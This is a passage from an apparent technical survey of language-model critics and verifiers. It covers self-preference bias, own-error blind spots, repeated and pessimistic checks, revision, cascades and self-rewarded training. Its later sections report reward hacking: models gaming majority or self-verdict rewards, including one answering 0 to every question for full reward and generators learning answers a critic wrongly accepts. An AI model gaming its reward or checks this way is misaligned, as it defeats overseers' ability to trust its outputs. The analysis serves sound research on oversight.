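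In a large benchmark, same-question pairs hardly affect the ordinary AUROC. If each of 1,000 questions has two right and two wrong answers, there are four million pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and only 4,000 of them (0.1%) compare answers to the same question.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the 2026 study of models that reuse their layers, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles to predict whether the final answer would be right, using only attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC across questions was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the model's token probabilities. On a second set of puzzles, the probe scored 0.68, the same as token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof.

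The probe had also picked up something besides difficulty, since it scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs of answers to the same question, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question facts together. But a simple program that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so the information was also visible in the text. The result is also narrow, because the probe scored the right answer higher in only 53% of pairs on school maths problems and 57% on another version of the model, and both confidence intervals included chance.

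Recognising hard questions is still useful if the system only has to decide whether to answer a question or pass it to a person, but not if it has to choose among several candidate answers.

The within-question AUROC leaves out every question that the generator always gets wrong, and the ordinary AUROC mixes those questions with all the others. Neither is enough to find the kinds of errors a critic misses, so the tester should separately report the false acceptance rate on the questions that the generator always gets wrong.

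## Why a model misses its own errors

When a critic accepts wrong answers in testing, the builder needs to know whether the model has the knowledge to reject them. A better check may be enough if it does, but repeating the same check won't help if it doesn't.

### Slips and false beliefs

A slip is an error that the model has the knowledge to expose. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but the model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. It reads the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it doesn't process the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. R1 is a different model, so this doesn't prove that V3 could have done the same, but a model that can spell the word and count its letters has the knowledge to catch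 this mistake.

A model can't detect that a belief is false if it knows nothing that contradicts it. Suppose a generator wrongly learned from its training text that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933, and learned nothing that contradicts this. If the same model then checks the answer "1933", it can only compare the answer with its own false belief, so it finds no error.

A self-check can therefore catch a slip, but the critic can catch a false belief only if it has information the generator lacked. That information could come from an encyclopedia or from a second model that learned the right year, although different models often share errors, as a later section explains.

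This argument assumes that the model used all the relevant information it had when it answered. Often it didn't, because a short answer gives it little computation for retrieving and combining facts. In a longer answer, the model might state that construction began in 1933 and took about four years. If asked when the bridge celebrated its fiftieth anniversary, it might answer 1987, which gives 1937 as the opening year. In either case the original error was a slip, even though it looked like a false belief.

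A model's internal state can also encode the right answer when its output is wrong, which is one reason to try a probe. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found this. But it also cites work that found that, for some errors, a model's internal state looked the same when it retrieved a wrong fact as when it retrieved a right one. Both findings can be true if the first mostly reflects slips and the second mostly reflects false beliefs.

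A builder can show that an error is a slip by finding a prompt, longer working or a probe that reliably brings out the right answer. Failing to find one doesn't prove the error is a false belief. In Jin and colleagues' audit of medical images, hiding the earlier answer and asking again rarely produced a right one, so most of those errors weren't slips that a simple retry could fix.

A model that doesn't know a fact sometimes gives a different wrong answer each time it is asked. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. An agreement score would catch this kind of guess, but not a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating, such as 1933.

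### A link between classifying and generating

Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that can't distinguish valid statements from errors must generate errors. Their result applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions well.

Take a set of plausible statements, of which |*V*| are valid and |*E*| are errors. Let *err* be the chance that a statement generated by the model is an error. The model also acts as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejects it otherwise. Half of the classifier's test consists of statements drawn from the training distribution, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half consists of errors picked uniformly at random. If the classifier gets a share *m* of this test wrong, then

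*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

The first correction, |*V*|/|*E*|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures calibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that has a probability above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in a base model, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and ordinary training should make that improvement.

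The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

1. Above the threshold, its mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. The accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to *err* as they add to *m*.
2. Below the threshold, its mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. These statements have twice as much probability in the training distribution as in the test, because valid statements fill only half the test. The model's total probability below the threshold differs from the training distribution's by at most δ. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of it can belong to valid statements, since there are |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest belongs to errors.

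Adding the two parts gives the bound. When each statement answers a question, the first correction becomes the largest number of valid answers any question has, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers any question has.

Birthdays make a good example because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Suppose a model has learned 80% of the birthdays in a set of questions and always gives those correctly. For the other 20%, it gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date for these people, including the right one. Their right dates make up 0.5 × 20% of the test, so *m* is 0.10. The share above the threshold is 80% both in the model's output and in the training distribution, so δ is 0. The bound is then

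*err* ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is almost exact here.

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only by seeing it. Kalai and colleagues show that for such facts, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. This bound must be lowered to correct for the amount of data, and the correction is larger when there is less data. If the share is 20%, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion, before subtracting δ.

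### Why the bound doesn't guarantee a good critic

The bound gives a minimum rate of generated errors, but it doesn't show that a critic made from the same model will catch them. In the birthday example, the classifier catches them all because it rejects every date the model only guesses. Suppose instead that the model knows 60% of the birthdays, and for the other 40% it splits its probability equally between the right date and one particular wrong date. A model could confuse 1937 and 1933 in the same way.

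| | Model guesses evenly among all dates | Model confuses two dates |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 20% | 40% |
| Answers that are wrong | 19.9% | 20% |
| Classifier's error rate on the test | 10% | 0.05% |
| Minimum error rate from the bound | 19.7% | None (the formula gives less than zero) |
| Own errors that the classifier accepts | 0% | 100% |

Both models are wrong about equally often, and δ is 0 for both. The second model's classifier is nearly perfect by the theorem's test, yet it accepts every error the model makes. The test picks wrong dates at random, so it almost never includes the one the model confuses with the right date. Rearranging the bound shows that a well-calibrated base model that rarely makes errors must be good at rejecting random errors, but the bound does not imply that the model is good at rejecting the errors it generates itself.

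The theorem also applies only to judging an answer by comparing its probability with a fixed threshold. A trained critic can use other evidence, and δ may no longer be small after further training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They also point out that a model could avoid all errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but such a model wouldn't be calibrated in their sense.

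### Judges prefer familiar text

A critic may also accept a wrong answer because the text resembles what its own model usually writes. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own model's output. When that output is wrong, self-preference leads to own-error dependence.

An early explanation relied on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. Perplexity is the inverse of the length-averaged plausibility score, so an answer with a plausibility of 0.83 has a perplexity of about 1.2. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured self-preference in eight models and found that it was especially high in GPT-4. The models rated low-perplexity text higher than human raters did, whether or not the models had written it. According to this explanation, a model favours its own text because that text has low perplexity under the model.

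This would be a serious problem for a critic head, which has to judge wrong answers that its own network found probable.

Some apparent self-preference is justified, since a strong model often writes the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared judges' choices with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own output more, but that much of this preference was accurate. Judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on questions they answered badly. A false belief would lead a model both to give a wrong answer and to prefer it, even if familiarity had no effect.

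Hard questions can also make a judge look biased toward its own answers. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes choose a wrong one, whichever model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from a model of similar ability. After this correction, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

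The effect also appears on tasks where a program can check whether an output is correct. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements such as containing no commas or passing a software test. They divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own failures by its average rate on failures from unrelated models. On code, this ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. On instruction-following, it was above 1 for 11 judges, but significantly so for only two.

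The highest ratio was 20, for GPT-5 on code, but GPT-5 could have reached it while accepting only a modest share of its own failures. Its verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall, so it must have accepted very few failures from other models, which makes the ratio large. GPT-5's failures may also be harder for any judge to spot. Unlike Jin and colleagues' odds ratio, this ratio doesn't account for how hard each generator's errors are to spot, although Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after controlling for task difficulty and judge quality.

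Familiarity explains only part of these preferences. Pombal and colleagues still found a bias on two benchmarks after controlling for perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a judge that compared answers in different languages. The correlation between differences in perplexity and the judge's preferences was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the other one was in Chinese.

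Judges may also favour their own answers because they recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that links self-preference to this ability, and they found the same link in their own tests. But the ability is in dispute. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) cites a later test of ten models that rarely recognised their own text more often than chance.

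A model can favour its own answers without being told which ones they are. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answers higher than the other models did. Even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements did this. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect, and showing who had written each answer reduced it slightly.

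Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, reasoning at length before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction from greater reasoning effort on instruction-following, although more work should expose a slip in a task like counting commas. The models and tasks differ, so builders should measure the effect on their own critic.

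### Whether a model has special access to its own correctness

Self-preference is a disadvantage of having a model judge its own answers. Self-judgment could also have an advantage if the model's internal state contains signs of its errors that no other model could detect. A probe that predicts the model's errors doesn't prove this, because another model reading the same question might predict them equally well.

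Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. When the answers were visible, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, including the answers Llama had written. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama got 78.3%.

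They then hid the answers, so that knowing the right one would help less. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because if Llama is right about 78% of the time, always predicting success would be about as accurate, and both models may have learned little.

An outside model can also learn from other models' graded answers. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such answers from eight models. It judged their answers better than eight separate critics, each trained on one model's answers, with average gains of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.04 in AUROC. Much of what a critic learns about one model's errors therefore seems to apply to others.

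Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real advantage. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If two models usually succeed on the same questions, a probe that detects whether the second model can answer correctly will also predict the first model's success.

Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal state or another model's after each had read only the question. On the full test sets, a model's own state gave no consistent advantage. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, the model's own state gave better predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. It gave no advantage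 on maths questions.

A model's own probe had only a small advantage on factual questions. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the gain in AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 and was statistically significant for all four models. On Mintaka, the third set, it was significant for only one. Judging from the published figures, Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.53 on the TriviaQA disagreements, little better than the best outside probe's 0.50, which is chance level.

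Looking only at questions where the two models disagree also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Any sign in its input that the outside model can answer correctly is now misleading, because on these questions one model is right exactly when the other is wrong. The gap is still evidence that a model's internal state carries information about that particular model's knowledge, but it may overstate how much reading that state helps a critic.

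The advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects retrieving facts, which depends on what each model has memorised, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends mainly on the problem. A head inside the generator might therefore help more with factual recall than with maths.

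### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Other researchers have asked whether a model can describe its own behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each one. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

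gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%. The researchers then replaced the explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. A model's own explanation was more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The model's access to its own written reasoning could explain some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning before they answer, also had an advantage.

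Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a right answer when a user objects. They showed each model the exact test questions and compared its predictions with measured behaviour across different conditions. The predictions matched the model's own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25. Asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked about as well as asking the model about itself.

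One of the nine tests measured accuracy on different academic subjects, which is closer to a critic's task. A model's accuracy by subject had a correlation of 0.83 with the average accuracy of other models, but only 0.43 with the model's own predictions. However, a model's special access to itself could add little in this test, because models mostly do poorly on the same subjects. After allowing for measurement noise, only about 4% of the variation was specific to one model.

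These studies don't contradict one another directly, because they measure different things.

| Study | What the predictor has to predict | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether an answer is right | None |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether the model will answer a question correctly | None overall, small on factual questions where models disagree |
| Mayne and colleagues | The model's decision in a similar case | 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points |
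| Blandfort and Pawar | How often the model behaves in a certain way | 0.02 in correlation |

Xiao and colleagues' test with visible answers is the closest to what a critic does, and it showed no benefit when a model judged its own answers. Good explanations don't make up for this. A model that has wrongly learned that the bridge opened in 1933 can still explain its answer faithfully, and the explanation may help someone predict its next answer.

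A builder can run Ashuach and colleagues' comparison on finished answers by training one probe on the generator's internal state and another on a second model's state as it reads the same answers. The builder then tests both probes on questions that only one of the models gets right. If the probes do equally well, reading the generator's state saves computation but gives the critic no extra information about the generator's errors.

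## Using the verdict to select, repeat, revise and retrain

A critic that accepts some wrong answers can still be useful, but the damage from a false acceptance depends on how the system uses the verdict. If the system only chooses among candidates, it releases one wrong answer, but if it retrains the generator on accepted answers, the generator may make that mistake more often.

### Sampling until the critic accepts

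One way to use a critic is to keep sampling answers until it accepts one. Suppose a generator gets a question right 10% of the time, and the critic accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, the critic accepts 9 right answers and 36 wrong ones. The first answer it accepts therefore has a 20% chance of being right, however many attempts the system allows.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that draws *N* samples, picks at random among the accepted ones and returns nothing if the critic rejects them all:

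chance of returning a right answer = (*a* / *s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

Here *a* is the chance that a sample is both right and accepted (0.09 in the example), and *s* is the chance that the critic accepts a sample, right or wrong (0.45).

| Samples | At least one is right | System returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 14% |
| 4 | 34% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
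| 100 | Over 99.9% | 20% |

Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes later attempts less reliable. Suppose the generator gets 500 easy questions right 90% of the time and always gets 500 hard ones wrong. The same critic checks one answer to each question, and the system retries the questions whose answers the critic rejects.

| Attempt | Questions still open | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
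|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 405 | 220 | 65% |
| 2 | 375 | 61 | 123 | 33% |
| 3 | 191 | 9 | 72 | 11% |

By the third attempt, nearly all the open questions are ones the generator can't answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after one attempt and abstain on the other 375 questions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a theoretical model that penalized wrong answers. The best number of attempts was at most three, even with no penalty on computation.

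Problems can vary widely in difficulty for the same model. In Iyengar's data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a 2024 model, averaged a 27% success rate on competition maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts each. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Abstaining can also reduce the number of problems solved. On a benchmark of real software faults, an AI agent fixed 32.5% with one attempt each. When a critic filtered out patches it scored below 0.5, the share fell to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some good patches and the system had nothing else to submit. These figures count a withheld patch as a failure, so a team for which a bad patch is worse than no patch might still want the filter. Iyengar's planning method, which learns from a small set of labelled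 answers, used no critic when there was one attempt, a lenient threshold when there were two, and a stricter one when there were four or more.

### Taking the highest score or weighting a vote

A system can also return the candidate with the highest score. Iyengar proves that as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of this choice approaches the share of right answers among candidates with the very highest scores. A few wrong answers with top scores can therefore lower accuracy when there are many candidates, which is probably why Cobbe and colleagues' critic did worse with more than 400.

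How well this works also depends on the questions. Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many imperfect critics, chose a correct answer for 86% to 93% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with about 81% using accept-or-reject verdicts from language models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when the system relied on a single verdict per candidate.

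A weighted vote, which *ETS* (2025) lists alongside these methods, adds up the scores of matching answers and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose the generator answers the bridge question with 1933 seven times and 1937 twice, and a good critic scores each 1933 at 0.3 and each 1937 at 0.8. Picking the single highest-scored answer gives 1937, which is correct. But the weighted vote picks 1933, because its scores total 2.1 and those for 1937 total only 1.6. The critic would have to score each 1933 below about 0.23 for 1937 to win.

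A strong critic can find correct answers that are too rare to win a vote, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out. With a weaker critic, a plain vote may be just as good. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026) compared the two methods on pools of 48 candidates in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*. The answer the critic scored highest was right on 81.0% of MATH problems and 64.2% of AIME problems, while the most common answer was right on 82.4% and 64.6%.

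They also built a controller that starts with four candidates and decides at each stage whether to return the answer the critic scored highest, return the most common answer or draw more samples. Three small heads estimate the chance of success for each option, and the controller subtracts a penalty for computation. It matched the 48-candidate vote on MATH and came within two points of it on AIME, using 55% of the computation.

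### Checking the same answer again

A system can check one answer several times instead of drawing more answers, and release it only if every check accepts it. A critic that accepts a wrong answer once is likely to accept it again, so repeated checks catch fewer errors than independent checks would. If ten checks were independent and each accepted 30% of wrong answers, together they would let through about six of every million wrong answers.

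*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models repeated checks by giving each wrong answer its own chance, α, of passing any one check. For example, suppose 25 of 100 wrong answers are deceptive and pass 90% of the time, while the other 75 pass 10% of the time. On average, 30 pass the first check, of which 22.5 are deceptive. If every wrong answer had a 30% chance of passing, 9 of those 30 would pass a second check. Here 21 pass, because most of the 30 are deceptive.

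Suppose a share *p* of the answers is right to begin with, and right answers always pass. A wrong answer passes all *k* checks with probability α<sup>*k*</sup>. If *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average of α<sup>*k*</sup> over the wrong answers, then

reliability after *k* checks = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *m*<sub>*k*</sub>)

With independent checks, every wrong answer has the same α, and *m*<sub>*k*</sub> shrinks by the same factor each time. Han instead lets α follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 1 / (*a* + *b* + 1). Then

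*m*<sub>*k*</sub> = *a*/(*a* + *b*) · (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) · … · (*a* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1)

A mean of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 give *a* = 0.7 and *b* ≈ 1.63. The first factor is 0.30, the second 0.51 and the third 0.62, so each successive check accepts a larger share of the wrong answers that reach it. The table assumes that half of the answers are right at the start.

| Checks | Reliability if checks were independent | Reliability with a correlation of 0.3 |
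|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After ten checks, 1.8% of the released answers are wrong, about 3,000 times the share that independence would predict.

A blind spot limits reliability. If 10% of wrong answers pass every check, *m*<sub>*k*</sub> can't fall below 0.1. If half the answers start out right, reliability can't exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%, however many checks the system runs.

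More checks can even do harm if the critic sometimes rejects right answers. Let *n*<sub>*k*</sub> be the share of right answers that pass all *k* checks. Reliability is then

*p* · *n*<sub>*k*</sub> / (*p* · *n*<sub>*k*</sub> + (1 − *p*) · *m*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Another check helps only if the remaining right answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones. In one of Han's examples, right answers pass a check 67% of the time on average, but few are almost certain to pass, and more of the wrong answers are almost certain to. Reliability rises from 69% after one check to a peak of 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. The first five checks also throw out 82% of the right answers.

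A builder can estimate the correlation by collecting the generator's wrong answers and having the critic judge each one twice. With *F* as the false acceptance rate,

correlation = (share accepted both times − *F*²) / (*F* · (1 − *F*))

If the critic accepts 30% of wrong answers in each round and 15.3% in both, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.30. Repeating the check is worthwhile when the correlation is near zero, but a different kind of check is probably better when it is high. Two verdicts per answer aren't enough to find the limit on reliability, though. With five, Han could hardly distinguish a case in which 10% of errors always passed from one in which those errors passed 97% of the time, and needed 50 to tell them apart.

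This is a single-author note, and Han tested the model only on synthetic data generated from the model's assumptions. The model describes repeated checks by one critic or very similar ones, because it uses the same α for every check of a given answer.

Iyengar's data from real critics support the idea that errors are shared. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of these answers were accepted by at least six models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio of the right-answer rate to the wrong-answer rate fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so the extra verdicts made an acceptance slightly less informative.

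On GPQA, nine verdicts cut false acceptance by a quarter, and the system returned correct answers 1 to 5 percentage points more often. A builder therefore needs to measure whether repeating the verdict helps on each task.

### Rejecting an answer if any check objects

A majority vote can overrule the one check that finds a real fault. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any check reports an error. On proofs of olympiad problems, this rule improved steadily with more checks, while a majority vote made little difference. DeepSeek's proof search, which ran 64 checks per proof, also gave objections special weight.

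Their most efficient version starts by checking the whole proof. It then checks each half, then each quarter, with instructions to examine that part closely, and stops once it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. On 1,000 graded proofs, this lowered GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18%, judging from the published scores, but its true acceptance rate also fell from 92% to 85%. An acceptance multiplied by 4.6, instead of 2.7, the odds that a proof was right.

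This rule works only if most objections identify real errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which a critic rejected a proof that the benchmark labelled correct.

| Critic | Cases reviewed | Serious error that the graders had missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
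| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The samples are small and the researchers judged the cases themselves, but the difference is large. For the Qwen model, most of these objections were baseless, so extra checks would reject many good proofs. Weaker models also lost more of their true acceptance rate in the benchmark results.

### Sending the verdict back for revision

A system can return a rejected answer to the generator with the critic's comments. This helps if the generator repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones:

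gain in right answers = (wrong answers rejected × repair rate) − (right answers rejected × spoiling rate)

The critic from the first section rejected 180 of 300 wrong answers and 70 of 700 right ones. If the generator revises the rejected answers, repairing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 20% of the right ones, it gains 54 right answers and loses 14, raising the total from 700 to 740. A critic with the average acceptance rates that Jin and colleagues measured on medical images would reject only 87 wrong answers and 133 right ones. With the same repair and spoilage rates, the generator would then gain about 26 right answers and lose about 27.

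The first critic also accepted 120 wrong answers, so the generator never revises them. If the critic keeps accepting them, accuracy can't rise above 88% even if every revision is correct. This may be why most of the wrong answers in Jin and colleagues' five-round test ended up approved. Each revision also gives the critic another chance to accept a wrong answer, as each new sample does in repeated sampling.

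Liang and Kawaguchi measured revision on 600 reasoning questions, scoring the results against known answers. Up to four rounds of critique and revision raised accuracy from 60.3% for the first draft to 68.8%. A controller that could accept the current draft, go back to an earlier answer or run another round reached 68.4% with about half the computation. The option to go back matters because a revision can make a correct draft wrong. The controller's advantage over simpler policies was small, since a fixed number of rounds chosen in advance reached 68.1% with 63% of the computation.

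Huang and colleagues tested revision on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3 Pro Preview revised each proof until its checks found no error or it ran out of rounds.

| Method | Points out of 42 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revision, with 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revision, with checks of progressively smaller parts | 22 | 985,000 |

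Most of the gain came from the third problem, where the most successful method raised the score from 0 points to 7. Both kinds of revision lowered the score on the fifth problem from 6 to 4. The researchers graded only one set of proofs per method, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. On 12 harder problems, the model also changed some correct solutions into wrong ones, although final accuracy improved considerably.

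A builder can't tell from the critic's own score whether revision is working. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a study of repeated judging and rewriting in which the score could keep rising while the quality of the text fell.

### Retraining through a cheap critic

Some systems save money with a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a critic decides which answers to replace with a stronger model's. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested cascades that also retrain the cheap model on the replacements. They withheld the known answers from the critic and used them only to measure its errors.

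They first varied the size of the cheap model, with GPT-4o mini as the critic. On school maths, the false acceptance rate rose from 12% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The larger model made fewer errors, but a larger share of them were convincing. On harder maths, a stronger critic, GPT-4.1, cut the false acceptance rate for a 7-billion-parameter model from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so almost half of the questions went to the expensive model.

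Iyengar found a similar pattern with software tests, which accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from a weak model and 31% of those from GPT-4o. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 critics that output a score accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators. The pattern disappeared when he set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. A builder should therefore remeasure the critic and reset its threshold after every round of retraining.

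Retraining made Rajput and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model worse. The share of wrong answers that reached users rose from 14% to as much as 32%, while the critic's estimate of that share stayed near 3%. The model probably got worse because its training data contained only the hardest questions, answered in another model's style. Repeated training also eventually broke its output format. The critic didn't cause the decline, but anyone relying on it to monitor the system would have missed the problem. These results come from one training run, so the gap between the true and estimated error rates is stronger evidence than exactly how either rate changed.

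Even successful retraining would provide no corrections for the errors the critic accepts. If 30% of a generator's answers are wrong and the critic accepts 40% of those, 12% of all answers are mistakes that never enter the training data. The generator may still fix some of them by learning from other examples. In a simulated task where retraining did help, the error rate users saw fell from 33% to 25%. When the system also treated accepted answers as correct examples, the rate fell only to 30%, because the training data included mistakes. Rajput and colleagues have not shown this effect in a language model.

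### Rewarding the generator with its own verdict

A builder can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, without known answers. Builders commonly reward answers that match the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why this mostly strengthens preferences the model already has. Under the objective *LaSeR* also starts from, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/β), where β again sets the penalty for changing the model. Real training steps make only part of this change.

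Suppose the generator starts by answering 1933 70% of the time and 1937 20% of the time, and each round doubles the odds of 1933. Over three rounds, the share of 1933 rises to 82%, 90% and then 95%, while the share of 1937 falls to 3%. If the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

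He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the majority reward worked at least as well as known answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had also found. Even with the most stable settings, accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems. The researchers tuned five self-generated rewards, and nearly all settings eventually failed. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low entropy produced repetition.

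They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, with a reward for confident answers. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. But when the model trained on problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. Training on small sets of problems also avoided the collapse, so the method may be useful for adapting a model to a few questions.

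In the worst cases, the model gives the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with a majority reward. For a question about a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it earned the full reward.

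*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to training on one problem changing the answers to others. A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain the collapse, because it predicts a different repeated answer for each problem. The paper finds that collapse gets worse with more training problems and when the starting model's answers are more varied. It is still unsettled when majority rewards can replace known answers, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

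Training can also use the model's own "Yes" verdict on an answer as the reward. If this training updates the critic too, the critic may learn to say "Yes" to every answer (always-yes collapse). Freezing the critic prevents this, but the generator can still learn to write bad answers that the critic accepts.

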